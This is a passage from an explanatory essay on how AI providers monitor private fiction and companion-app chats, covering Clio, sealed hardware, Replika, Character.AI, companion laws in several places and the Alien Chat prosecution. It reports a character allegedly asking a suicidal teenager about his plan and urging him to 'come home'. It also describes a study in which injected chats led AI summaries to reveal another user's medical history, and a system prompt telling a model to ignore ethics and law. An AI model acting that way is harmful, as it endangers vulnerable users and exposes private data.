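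Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's classifiers. They sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked for a translation. They also flagged harmless chats, including job seekers' questions about their own CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The strongest practical argument for grouped analysis is probably that it lets a company learn that its violence filter wrongly flags fantasy games, and no reviewer has to read the games.

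Software still processes every chat in the sample, and staff can sometimes trace a group of chats back to individual accounts. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, then removed them. It restricts such safety work to a small number of authorised staff, and said in 2024 that it did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's results. An individual writer's protection therefore depends partly on company policy.

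It also depends on models following instructions to leave things out. *Cliopatra* (2026), a study of attacks on this kind of system, found that an outsider who inserted specially written chats could sometimes get the summaries to reveal another user's medical history. Researchers at Google have proposed Urania, a system that uses differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds random noise so that no single chat can change the published results much. Urania gives a firmer guarantee, but its results are less detailed.

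### Checks on the user's device

Another way to keep staff out of private sessions is to run the check on the user's phone or computer. The effect on privacy depends on what the software does when it finds something.

Apple's best-known scanning plan, announced in August 2021, would have had iPhones compare photos with the fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. After about 30 matches, an Apple employee could have looked at them and reported the user to NCMEC. Within weeks, researchers had created harmless pictures that produced false matches. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that whoever controlled the list of fingerprints could extend such scanning to any other content without users being able to tell. Apple paused the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022.

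Software that only warns or blocks is much easier to defend. Apple's Communication Safety feature blurs nude images that arrive on a child's phone, and Apple doesn't learn that it has. The Salus app blocks abuse material on the devices of people who want to stop viewing it. In *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology*, prospective users and others wanted the block alert to be discreet. Eleven interviewees favoured a neutral message and twelve preferred one that pointed to support. A few wanted to write their own, such as a reminder that they could lose their family. Some asked to change the message so they wouldn't become numb to it, which is sensible because the reminders on Pigg Party wore off quickly.

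For fiction, a small classifier on the phone could hide a forbidden paragraph as it arrives, and only the user would know. But it would classify a long story less accurately than a large model on a server, and a skilled user could remove it. A provider worried about liability is unlikely to rely on it alone.

### Sealed hardware

End-to-end encryption protects a message between two people because only their devices can read it. In a chat with a hosted model, one end is the provider's computer. Sealed processing is meant to keep the provider from reading the chat on that computer while the model runs.

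The technique relies on chips that keep a program's memory encrypted, so that the people who operate the machine can't read it. The chip also issues a signed statement of which software it is running. Before sending anything, the user's app checks this statement against a public record of approved software. It then encrypts the prompt so that only that machine can decrypt it. The model writes its reply inside the machine, which encrypts the reply for the user. If the approved software works as described, the machine keeps no copy. Apple has used a system of this kind for some AI features since 2024. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messenger Signal, has applied the idea to a general assistant called Confer.

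The sealed machine can handle refusals, candidate replies and warnings internally, so a provider could forbid certain scenes without being able to read the rest. The provider would still know who had an account, when they connected and roughly how much they wrote.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper could often recognise the topic of an encrypted chat from the size and timing of the data. TEE.fail, an attack also demonstrated in 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the secret keys that sealed hardware depends on. Chip makers reply that they don't claim to protect against someone who can open up the machine. That limit is reasonable for most threats, but here the provider, or the data centre it rents from, can open up the machine. Sealed hardware is still a large improvement on an ordinary server, because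 a curious employee could no longer just look up a story.

### When the user reveals a real plan

The middle view is hardest to defend when the user isn't writing fiction. Darren Zhou told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Even if the model had refused every request and suggested a counsellor, the woman would not have known about the threat. By OpenAI's count, its model declined more than 1,800 of Jesse Van Rootselaar's prompts, but the refusals protected no one in Tumbler Ridge. Similarly, if a user describes abusing a real child, the model's refusal to continue does not get the child out of the house.

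Supporters can reply that a provider could add a narrow exception. Altman proposed one in his September 2025 post. He wrote that OpenAI was developing security features to keep chats private even from its employees, but that automated systems would watch for serious misuse, and the most critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might go to a human reviewer. That November, the company said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device. For users who are in danger themselves, OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would let adults choose a trusted contact to notify.

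Opponents answer that software has to examine everyone's sessions to find the few that fit the exception. The same software scans the novelist's murder chapter and Zhou's messages, and the novelist knows the chapter is being scanned. A company can also widen the list of critical risks later, as critics feared would happen with Apple's photo scanning.

The counter-reply is right about the scanning, since a provider that filters its model's output already runs software on every session. But the exception also sends a result outside the session with the user's name attached, and that calls for a much higher standard of accuracy. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one user in a thousand. Among 800 million weekly users, 800,000 people would lose a paragraph, which is annoying but tolerable. If the same filter decided whose sessions staff read, staff would read the drafts of 800,000 innocent people.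 A provider that wants both a filter and an exception therefore needs a separate trigger for each, with a far higher threshold for human review.

Sealed hardware could make the exception easier to check. The program that releases conversations would be part of the approved software, so if the provider published its code, outsiders could see what triggers a release and notice if the company widened the criteria. But people planning violence could also read the code and learn what not to type. A provider could keep the classifier's details secret and publish only the categories and the number of conversations released, but then users would again have to trust the provider's account of how the classifier treats a fictional murder scene.

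## Monitoring disputes on companion apps

Limiting the model does little harm to a user who only wants a text, such as a novelist whose paragraph is blocked. Companion app users often want a particular character, and a filter that changes how that character behaves can hurt them far more.

A user who tells an AI girlfriend "I can't go on without you" may be writing a line in a romance, speaking sincerely about the relationship or expressing suicidal thoughts, and may not be sure which. Each of the three main views on monitoring has trouble with such a message. A companion app replies to the user, and its maker can profit from the user's attachment, which weakens the comparison to a diary made by people who would leave private sessions alone. Human review would show strangers what the user said in an intimate conversation, and the need to protect others can't justify it when the only person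 in danger is the user, as is often the case. Restricting only the model can also hurt the user, though it sounds gentler, because it changes the behaviour the user is attached to.

### Replika in 2023

Replika, an app made by the American company Luka, lets users name an animated character and talk to it as a friend or romantic partner. In early February 2023, users found that their characters abruptly changed the subject whenever a conversation turned sexual. Luka had not announced the change, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. The change only limited what the model would say.

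Replika users grieved, and one told their character that what was left of her was a "brain damaged husk". A moderator of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. One-star reviews lowered the app's rating on Google's store to 3.3 in the reporter's region and reportedly to 2.6 in Sweden.

Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said that the company could not easily make unfiltered models safe for everyone, and that she had always meant Replika for companionship. Users didn't believe her second claim, because Luka's adverts had offered "hot roleplay" and "NSFW pics". But Luka did need to address complaints from other users, who had said in January, as PC Gamer notes, that Replika made sexual advances they didn't want. A setting to turn off the erotica might have satisfied them without taking it from everyone else. In late March, Luka restored erotic role-play for users who had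 joined before February 1.

On February 2, 2023, the same week that the filter appeared, the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because the app had no real age check and gave replies unsuitable for children. Kuyda denied that the order had prompted the filter. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy notice and had not checked ages. It also found that the age check Luka added later was still deficient. Filtering what adults could write did not correct these failings, though it indirectly addressed the risk to children who had got in.

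The best detailed evidence of how users felt is what they wrote to each other. For *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues collected 1,993 posts from the main Replika forum in May 2024, about half of them the most popular posts of 2023. They analysed 111 posts and 4,401 comments, stopping when further posts raised no new themes. Many users treated Replika like a close friend or romantic partner and told it about their personal lives, mental health and sexual preferences. Some described feeling betrayed or abandoned when an update brought restrictions or bugs.

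People who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached to the app than those who don't, and popular posts are probably more dramatic than typical ones. The researchers also didn't know the users' ages or backgrounds. Their study is therefore good evidence that a sudden filter can cause real distress, but not of how many of Replika's millions of users felt it. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, combined an analysis of the February 2023 change with experiments and also found evidence of distress. Users who felt that the update had replaced their companion's identity were more likely to mourn the old companion and to value the new version less.

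A provider can avoid some of this harm without reading any chats by announcing a change in advance, explaining it, and letting existing users keep the old behaviour for a while. Luka gave existing users that option only after weeks of protest. The distress is a reason to take care with model-side limits on companion apps, but it doesn't make human review more attractive, because the chats that Henriksen and colleagues describe are among those users would least want an employee to read.

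### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

Two former Google engineers launched Character.AI in 2022. Users could invent characters and role-play with ones that other people had shared. The company blocked explicit sexual content, and users petitioned against the filter. They complained that it interrupted ordinary romances and fights and made the characters dull. Unlike Latitude after the AI Dungeon dispute, Character.AI kept its restrictions.

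Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of role-play on Character.AI, mainly with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her complaint describes a sometimes sexual romance in which Setzer told the character he was thinking about killing himself. In one exchange the character, still in role, begged him not to hurt himself. In another, the complaint alleges, it asked whether he had a plan and then dismissed his doubts. In their last conversation he promised to come home to the character, and it urged him to do so.

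The filter that users had been fighting looked for explicit sex, so it was poorly suited to protecting Setzer. A classifier for suicidal talk would easily have caught his direct statements, and could have made the model drop the role and point him to help. His last conversation would have been much harder to catch, because it reads like a romance scene unless the reader knows what he had said earlier. A classifier that judged each message separately would probably have missed it. The case is therefore a good argument for software that considers the whole conversation, but a weaker one for human review, because a reviewer working through a queue might not have reached his chat in time. When Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned self-harm or suicide to a suicide prevention line.

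Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protected what its characters said. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, which resembles the freedom to read that Julie Cohen defended in 1996.

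The question matters for private fiction because a law restricting what a character can say is much easier to defend if the character's lines are a product feature than if they are speech. The user's own lines are speech either way. Conway's ruling left the question open, and no higher court took it up in this case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms.

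In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25 and would be limited to two hours a day until then. It offered them Stories instead, a format in which they make choices to steer a guided plot. To identify minors, the company combined its own age-estimation software with checks by Persona, which OpenAI also uses.

Limiting teenagers to menu choices is strict, but it gives the company far less private writing to scan. The limit also ended the free-form writing that some teenagers valued, including those who used Character.AI alongside the fiction site Wattpad, and guided plots are a poor substitute for writing their own stories.

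### What New York and California require

New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that the companion isn't human, and repeat this at least every three hours during a session. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

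California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a published protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps against certain sexual content. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

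Neither law orders anyone to read every message, but operators must scan every private role-play with software to detect suicidal thoughts, because they can't know in advance which sessions contain them. This scanning covers adults writing tragic romances as well as teenagers in crisis. The laws contain no general exemption for fiction. California exempts video game bots, but only if they stay on the subject of the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A role-play app for adults would have difficulty meeting those conditions.

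The scanning these laws require is nonetheless fairly mild. The operator has to show the user a notice, but doesn't have to show the session to an employee or send it to the police. If the software misreads a death scene, the writer sees a telephone number they didn't need. This could irritate someone acting out the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, particularly if it happened every few minutes, but missing a child who is actually suicidal would be much worse. California's rule on what the chatbot may produce could do more damage to fiction. A cautious operator might stop characters from mentioning suicide at all, which would prevent an adult from writing seriously about a suicide in the family.

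The companion laws come closer to ordering a search than the American law on child abuse images, which leaves searching voluntary. They probably raise fewer Fourth Amendment problems than an order to search for crimes would, because the result goes to the user. But if an operator found something else during the required scan and referred the user to the police, a defence lawyer could argue that the state had compelled the search.

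There has been little enforcement so far. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote to companion companies in November 2025 to tell them the law was in force. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under consumer protection and privacy law. California depends heavily on private lawsuits. Until the first annual reports arrive in 2027, outsiders won't know how often operators' detectors respond to a user, let alone how often the user was writing a story.

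### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules go further because they regulate the relationship itself. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison by a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the American laws let adults decide how intimate they become with a machine and intervene only in extreme situations such as suicide and self-harm. China treats users as vulnerable and expects providers to build social values into the product. A separate Fudan report, *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), presents emotional dependence and manipulation as growing risks and cites Garcia's lawsuit.

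Five government bodies published the Chinese measures on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures prohibit AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026). They also prohibit services that lead to emotional dependence. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* lists Article 12 as a user identification requirement. Providers that don't comply can be held liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

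A ban on emotional dependence is harder to enforce in a private session than a ban on a type of scene, because no single message proves that someone is dependent. A provider would have to follow the same person for weeks, recording how often they return, what they talk about and how they react when the character is unavailable. A December 2025 draft of the measures took this approach, requiring providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. If a user explicitly proposed suicide, an employee was to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A user who thought their role-play was private could therefore find themselves talking to an employee.

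董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, support the new measures but criticise them for sorting vulnerable users by a single standard. They want regulators to consider users' mental state as well. This would probably protect some adults whom an age limit misses, but a person or program would have to judge the mental state of users who thought they were only role-playing a romance. A user can prove their age once, but the provider would have to keep checking their mental state because it changes.

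The large companies mostly avoided these difficulties by leaving the market. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps because of the July rule. Li Linlin, a user quoted in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Others spoke of an "emotional void", Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported in September. Stanciuc adds that some suspected the government really wanted to raise the birth rate.

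The reaction resembles the grief over Replika, but this time users lost the whole companion and could not hope a company would relent. Closing an app at least ends the scanning of new chats, but it treats a lonely adult, a teenager and a person writing a serial romance the same way.

### The Alien Chat prosecution

China had also applied its obscenity law to companion apps before the new measures. Alien Chat, a companion app that two developers built on foreign language models, went online in June 2023. In April 2024, police arrested the developers after a user complained to the authorities, and the app stopped working.

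The app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan, roughly half a million dollars. According to 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), which draws on the trial judgment, police randomly sampled 150 paying users and 12,495 segments of their chats, and classed 3,618 segments (29%) as obscene. Those segments came from 141 of the 150 users (94%), so most conversation on the app was not sexual, but nearly every customer used it for sex at some point. Users had produced more than four million segments, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026).

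In September 2025, a Shanghai district court convicted the developers of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court's main evidence of intent was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user types. According to Zhang's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (2026), these instructions allowed the model to produce explicit sexual content and to ignore morality, ethics and law. The developers said they had only wanted livelier and more emotional conversations. Zhou Xiaoyang, the lawyer for one of them, added that the foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway, according to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

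The court also criticised Alien Chat's developers for not substantively reviewing what users typed or what the model replied, though they did review the backgrounds that users wrote for characters. In the court's view, this broke China's rules on generative AI. Chinese developers who want to avoid prison therefore have a strong reason to scan every private chat. After the arrests, some other developers expanded their lists of sensitive words and invited users to test their filters, the South China Morning Post reported.

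The lawyers disagreed most about whether anyone had disseminated anything. Zhou argued that each chat was between one user and a program, that the user had steered it, and that nobody had shared it. He asked how the chats had harmed the users. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers had at most helped users generate pornography, and he questioned punishing them for that when nobody had charged the users.

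刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, reports that the accusation against one of the developers changed at each stage of the case. Police detained him on suspicion of producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved his arrest for producing and disseminating it, among other things, but charged him only with disseminating it. The trial court convicted him only of producing it. According to Zhang, the court accepted that one-to-one chats lacked the features of dissemination but held that they still did serious social harm.

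On December 3, 2026, the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court ruled on the appeal. It convicted both developers of producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left their sentences unchanged. The court had heard an expert witness in May on technical questions such as whether the models had obvious defects.

The new wording means that the developers of a private chat app can be guilty of dissemination, but the verdict alone doesn't show why. The court may have thought that an app disseminates obscene text by delivering it to thousands of paying customers, even if each customer sees a different text. American courts similarly distinguish keeping obscene material from supplying it. Alternatively, the court may have relied on Alien Chat's public features, which ranked popular characters and rewarded the users who created them. Under the first reasoning, any hosted service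 that writes erotica for its customers is at risk in China. Under the second, a developer could reduce the risk by removing the rankings and rewards.

A judge in another Chinese case wanted courts to treat private exchanges more leniently. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, convicted six men over a foreign-hosted service that sold erotic chats and generated over 370,000 still images, and sentenced them to between 37 and 46 months in prison. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that users who picked a character and typed instructions were acting within a framework that the developers controlled, so the developers were the producers. But Zhu also said that sentencing should distinguish closed interaction from public dissemination, and should discount totals that are high only because a machine can produce so much, according to 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). By that reasoning, a provider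 is still responsible for what happens in a private session, even though the privacy reduces the harm.

None of the reports mentions charges against the Alien Chat users. The users still lost their privacy, because investigators read the intimate chats of 150 people to show what the developers had done. A provider that keeps such chats creates evidence against itself, and users cannot control who reads it.

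### Age, dependence and closer watching

Supporters of closer monitoring can make a stronger case for companion apps than for writing tools. Companion companies profit when users become attached, and some design for it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found small companion sites that made money from emotional attachment, often with weak age checks and with private chats open to the developers. A company that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on its product has a greater duty to notice trouble than one that sells a word processor. Teenagers may also be less able to judge when a character is leading them somewhere dangerous, and they can't fully consent to the risk.

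That establishes a duty of care, but companies can meet much of it without reading users' conversations. They can count hours, enforce breaks, send fewer messages that urge users to return, and stop characters from pleading when a user wants to leave. Character.AI's two-hour limit and the three-hour reminders in American laws require only a timer. These measures also address dependence more directly than reading does, because usage records already show how often someone returns to the same character, while a reviewer who read the conversations would also learn intimate details.

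Suicidal talk is different because a clock can't detect it. Scanning for it is justified on companion apps for adults as well as children, provided that the user receives the result and the software considers the earlier conversation. Some evidence suggests that the companion itself can help. In a survey of 1,006 student users of Replika by Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024), 30 said without being prompted that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These self-reports don't prove that Replika saved anyone, especially as the study had no comparison group. But they are a reason not to cut off the character whenever the word "suicide" appears, since a user in despair may listen to the companion before they would call a helpline.

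Defenders of adult privacy respond to concerns about young users by proposing that companies give teenagers a restricted product and adults an unrestricted one, instead of monitoring everyone. This is better than applying a teenager's rules to a 40-year-old novelist, and Character.AI has shown that a company can build the restricted version. But the company has to know who is an adult, and OpenAI's age checks for ChatGPT show how hard that is. Checking identity documents links a user's legal identity to their erotic role-play, unless an outside firm does the check and tells the company only whether the user is an adult.

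Separate products also don't solve the problem of teenagers who don't want the restricted one. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that banned users moved to uncensored alternatives as the large platforms tightened their rules. A strict rule at Character.AI may therefore drive the most determined teenagers to a site where one developer reads the chats and nobody checks for suicidal messages. That weakens the case for very strict limits at the big companies unless regulators also enforce age checks at the small ones.

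Age checks don't protect adults who become dependent, and many of the people who mourned Replika were presumably adults. But adults can choose unwise relationships with machines, as they do with one another, and a company that has made the attachment worse can change its design. Dependence is a poor reason for an employee to read an adult's role-play. The employee could do little except restrict the character or close the account, and the experience of Replika's users suggests that either could leave a dependent person worse off.

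## Does violent or abusive fiction signal real danger?

People who want providers to read violent or abusive stories often conflate three claims: that the story harms somebody simply by existing, that writing it makes the writer more likely to do something similar, and that it reveals a writer's existing intention to do so. Each claim needs different evidence and calls for a different response. If writing such stories made people dangerous, a provider could reduce the danger by training its model to refuse, without identifying who had asked. But refusing would only remove a warning sign if the stories revealed danger without causing it.

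### Harm from the story itself

It's hard to say whom a story about invented people harms if nobody else reads it. The evidence of harm is much stronger for AI-generated images. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 to be realistic child sexual abuse (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Some offenders train their image generators on photographs of real victims, which exploits those children again. On one dark web forum, the analysts found 202 custom models, including some that produced likenesses of identified victims.

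A story can also harm a real person if it names her and she or others learn of it. A student who learned that a classmate had written her into a rape scene would have good reason to feel frightened and humiliated. But she will probably learn of a scene written in a private session only if the writer tells her, the provider leaks it or somebody reports it. That harm is a reason to keep the story private, unless the story also shows that she is in danger.

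### Does fantasy lead to abuse or replace it?

Researchers and child-protection groups disagree about whether sexual fiction about minors makes abuse more likely. The Internet Watch Foundation argues in a report that AI-generated abuse material "fuels sexual interest in children", makes extreme violence seem normal and raises the risk that viewers will abuse a child in person. The charity says the report draws mainly on its own expertise, so the report is better evidence of what offenders make and say than of what causes them to offend. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, another of the charity's pages, says more cautiously that such images "can increase" the risk.

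*Validating the Utility of the Wilson Sex Fantasy Questionnaire* (2019) describes two plausible ways that fantasy could contribute to offending. Fantasising may strengthen desire, because masturbation relieves the urge briefly but may heighten it later. It may also work as rehearsal by giving a person a script to follow in real life. According to the same paper, though, nobody yet understands in detail how fantasy influences offending.

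The opposing argument is that fiction gives people who are attracted to children an outlet that involves no child. Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, reviewed research on material ranging from written stories to dolls and found very little data. They thought fiction could raise the risk of abuse for some people and lower it for others. Some people attracted to children manage that risk by avoiding masturbation altogether, while others use fantasies to keep away from real abuse images.

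One study in the review found that owners of child-like dolls were less likely to express a proclivity for abuse than non-owners who were attracted to children. This is consistent with the dolls serving as an outlet, but the two groups may have differed before the owners bought the dolls.

The largest recent comparison is a conference poster, *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025), based on an anonymous survey of about 3,000 users of a darknet forum for people attracted to children. It compared users who had viewed only fictional material, including animated and AI-generated material, with those who had also viewed images of real children.

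| What users reported having done | Fictional material only (1,196 users) | Fictional and real material (1,807 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual contact with a child offline | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a real child | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Arrest, charge or conviction for a sexual offence | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a fictional child, such as role-play | 38.5% | 39.0% |

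Sexual role-play with a fictional child, in the last row, is the behavior closest to a session with a model. It was equally common in both groups, so knowing that a user had done it would not help a reviewer tell which group the user belonged to. Knowing that a user had used real abuse images would help much more.

The survey can't show that fiction prevents abuse. It relied on what people admitted at a single point in time, and people who avoid illegal images may be more law-abiding in other ways too. It also had no comparison group of people who used neither kind of material. The users of fiction were not free of risk either, since about a fifth of them rated their inclination to have sexual contact with a child above the lowest point on a five-point scale.

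Most of the evidence for escalation is retrospective. In *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (2026), men who had offended online commonly described losing interest in legal adult pornography and seeking more extreme material. IPPPRI, a research institute at Anglia Ruskin University, found that some members of dark web forums had moved from milder AI-generated abuse images to more severe ones. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (2023), an analysis of press reports, describes a man with a large collection of cartoon and computer-generated material who feared it would lead him to do worse.

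These accounts deserve serious attention, particularly when a person describes the effect on himself. But studies of offenders leave out everyone who used similar material and did not offend. *Crossing the Line* (de Roos and Willkomm, 2026) avoided part of this problem by surveying 228 men who were not in treatment. Escalation was disproportionately common for more extreme and niche pornography. However, the study surveyed the men only once and asked about pornography, so the results provide little evidence about what happens to people who write stories.

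A better method is to follow people over time. *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* (2009) describes a study that followed men convicted over real abuse images. In two and a half years, 1.3% committed a new sexual offence involving physical contact, although 24% of the sample had a conviction for such an offence against a minor. These figures exclude undetected crimes. The men had also used real images, so the results are at best a rough guide to people who write fiction.

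The evidence is too weak to establish that written fiction normalises abuse or substitutes for it, and no study described here tested role-play with a chatbot. A provider can still refuse to write sexual scenes about children without proving that such scenes cause abuse, but it would need much better evidence to treat the user as a probable abuser.

Researchers know even less about whether writing violent fiction makes people violent. Video games are the nearest well-studied comparison. In 2020, the American Psychological Association said there was not enough evidence to conclude that violent games cause violent behaviour, though it found a small link with milder aggression such as yelling and pushing.

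### What school attackers had written

The best-known figures on violent writing come from the *Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative*, which the US Secret Service and the Department of Education published in 2002 and reissued in 2004. Its researchers examined 37 attacks on American schools between 1974 and 2000, using police, school, court and mental health records, and interviewed ten of the 41 attackers. Thirty-seven percent of the attackers had shown an interest in violence in their own writing, such as poems, essays and journal entries. Fewer had shown an interest in violent films (27%), books (24%) or video games (12%).

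That figure, 37%, is the share of attackers who wrote about violence. A teacher who is reasonably worried about a violent essay needs to know the share of students who write about violence that become attackers. To work that out, the teacher would also have to know how many ordinary students write about violence. If 37% of them do, a student who writes a violent essay is no more likely than average to become an attacker. If only 10% do, that student is 3.7 times as likely as average, which is still extremely unlikely, because there were 41 attackers in about 25 years among tens of millions of students.

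The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't supply the missing figure. Investigators read an attacker's notebooks after a shooting, but not those of the attacker's classmates. The 37% also includes journal entries, some of which may have been plain statements of anger or intent, so the share of attackers who wrote violent fiction could be considerably lower.

The same study found a more useful warning sign. In 81% of cases, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. That person was usually a friend, classmate or sibling.

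### When people reveal a plan

Threat-assessment researchers use the term "leakage" when someone communicates to a third party an intent to harm a target. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) examined public records on 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019 and found leakage in 79 cases (46.5%). Of the 13 who attacked schools below college level, 12 had leaked their plans.

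Leakage was more common among shooters who had received counselling or had been suicidal, and it had no clear association with a desire for fame. Peterson and colleagues concluded that leakage is often a cry for help and warned that a punitive response could make the crisis worse. They had no comparison group of people who said similar things but hurt nobody. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* (2025) notes that many people show the patterns associated with mass shooters but only a tiny fraction attack.

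The definition of leakage doesn't fit a private story easily, because a novelist alone with a model may not be trying to tell anyone anything. In two thirds of the cases Peterson and colleagues found, the shooter had told somebody in person, and only ten of the 79 had leaked online. However, Mary Ellen O'Toole's *The School Shooter* (2000), the FBI report that helped establish the idea of leakage, says that people can leak their intentions through stories, poems, diary entries and drawings. Some researchers also use a broader term, "leaking", which *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* (2024) defines to include fantasies and an interest in similar crimes. That definition may identify more future attackers, but most crime writers would also meet it.

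What matters is which details connect the text to the real world. O'Toole tells assessors to look for specific, plausible details:

- **Target.** A story needs a victim, but it doesn't need the full name of the writer's former manager.
- **Means.** A character can own any weapon. It is more worrying if the user says, outside the story, that they have bought one.
- **Timing.** A date in the plot matters less than a date on which the user could really act, such as the manager's next shift.
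- **Rehearsal.** Following a real person, visiting the place or practising with a weapon takes the plan off the page.

Any one of these details proves little, since novelists use real streets and people write angry scenes about their bosses. Several together are a good reason to look more closely, especially if they appear in messages outside the story. For this reason, the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages about access to guns and a real shopping centre were more alarming than the stories.

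But a provider that waited for all four would miss many attackers. Of the 79 shooters who leaked, 44 had spoken only of violence in general. Others reveal their plans too late. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (2026) found that Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people in Pittsburgh in 2018, wrote only one post that counted as leakage, about a minute before the attack.

### *United States v. Valle*

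These tests are hard to apply to elaborate fantasies about real people, as in the case of Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer. Valle spent his nights on a fetish website, where he and strangers discussed kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. He sent the strangers photographs of the women, including his wife. In September 2012 she put spyware on their shared laptop, found messages about killing her, moved out with their baby and contacted the federal authorities.

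Prosecutors charged Valle with conspiring to kidnap several of the women. A jury found him guilty on March 12, 2013 (*United States v. Valle*, Southern District of New York). It also convicted him of misusing a police database to look up a woman he had discussed kidnapping. The trial judge, Paul Gardephe, overturned the conspiracy verdict in 2014, and the Second Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *United States v. Valle* (2015). The appeals court also threw out the database conviction because the hacking law was ambiguous about employees who misuse access they are allowed to have.

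The court overturned Valle's conspiracy conviction largely because the messages the prosecution classed as real resembled those it classed as fantasy. An FBI agent testified that his team had classed Valle's conversations with 21 of 24 people as fantasy and those with the other three as real, because the real ones mentioned names, dates and activities that a kidnapping would involve. But the fantasy conversations did too. In both groups Valle offered to kidnap women for money, claimed to have watched them and described equipment he didn't own. One evening he discussed kidnapping the same woman in a "real" chat and, an hour later, in a "fantasy" one.

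The supposedly real plans also made little sense. Valle had agreed to kidnap three women on the same day in Manhattan, Ohio and either India or Pakistan. He never learned his correspondents' real names or spoke to them by phone, and he let the dates pass without comment. The court held that no reasonable jury could find a genuine agreement beyond reasonable doubt. Judge Barrington Parker wrote that fantasising about a crime is legal, even when the fantasy involves violence against somebody the person knows.

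Judge Chester Straub dissented. He feared that judges were taking over the jury's job of deciding what a defendant meant, and he denied that Valle had been punished for his thoughts. He focused on the plan to kidnap Kimberly Sauer, a friend of Valle's from college. Valle had sent a correspondent in England, Dale Bolinger, a document he called a "blueprint" and had searched online for how to kidnap someone. He had also travelled to Maryland, where he drove past Sauer's workplace and had lunch with her. Valle later told an agent that Bolinger was "more serious" than the others.

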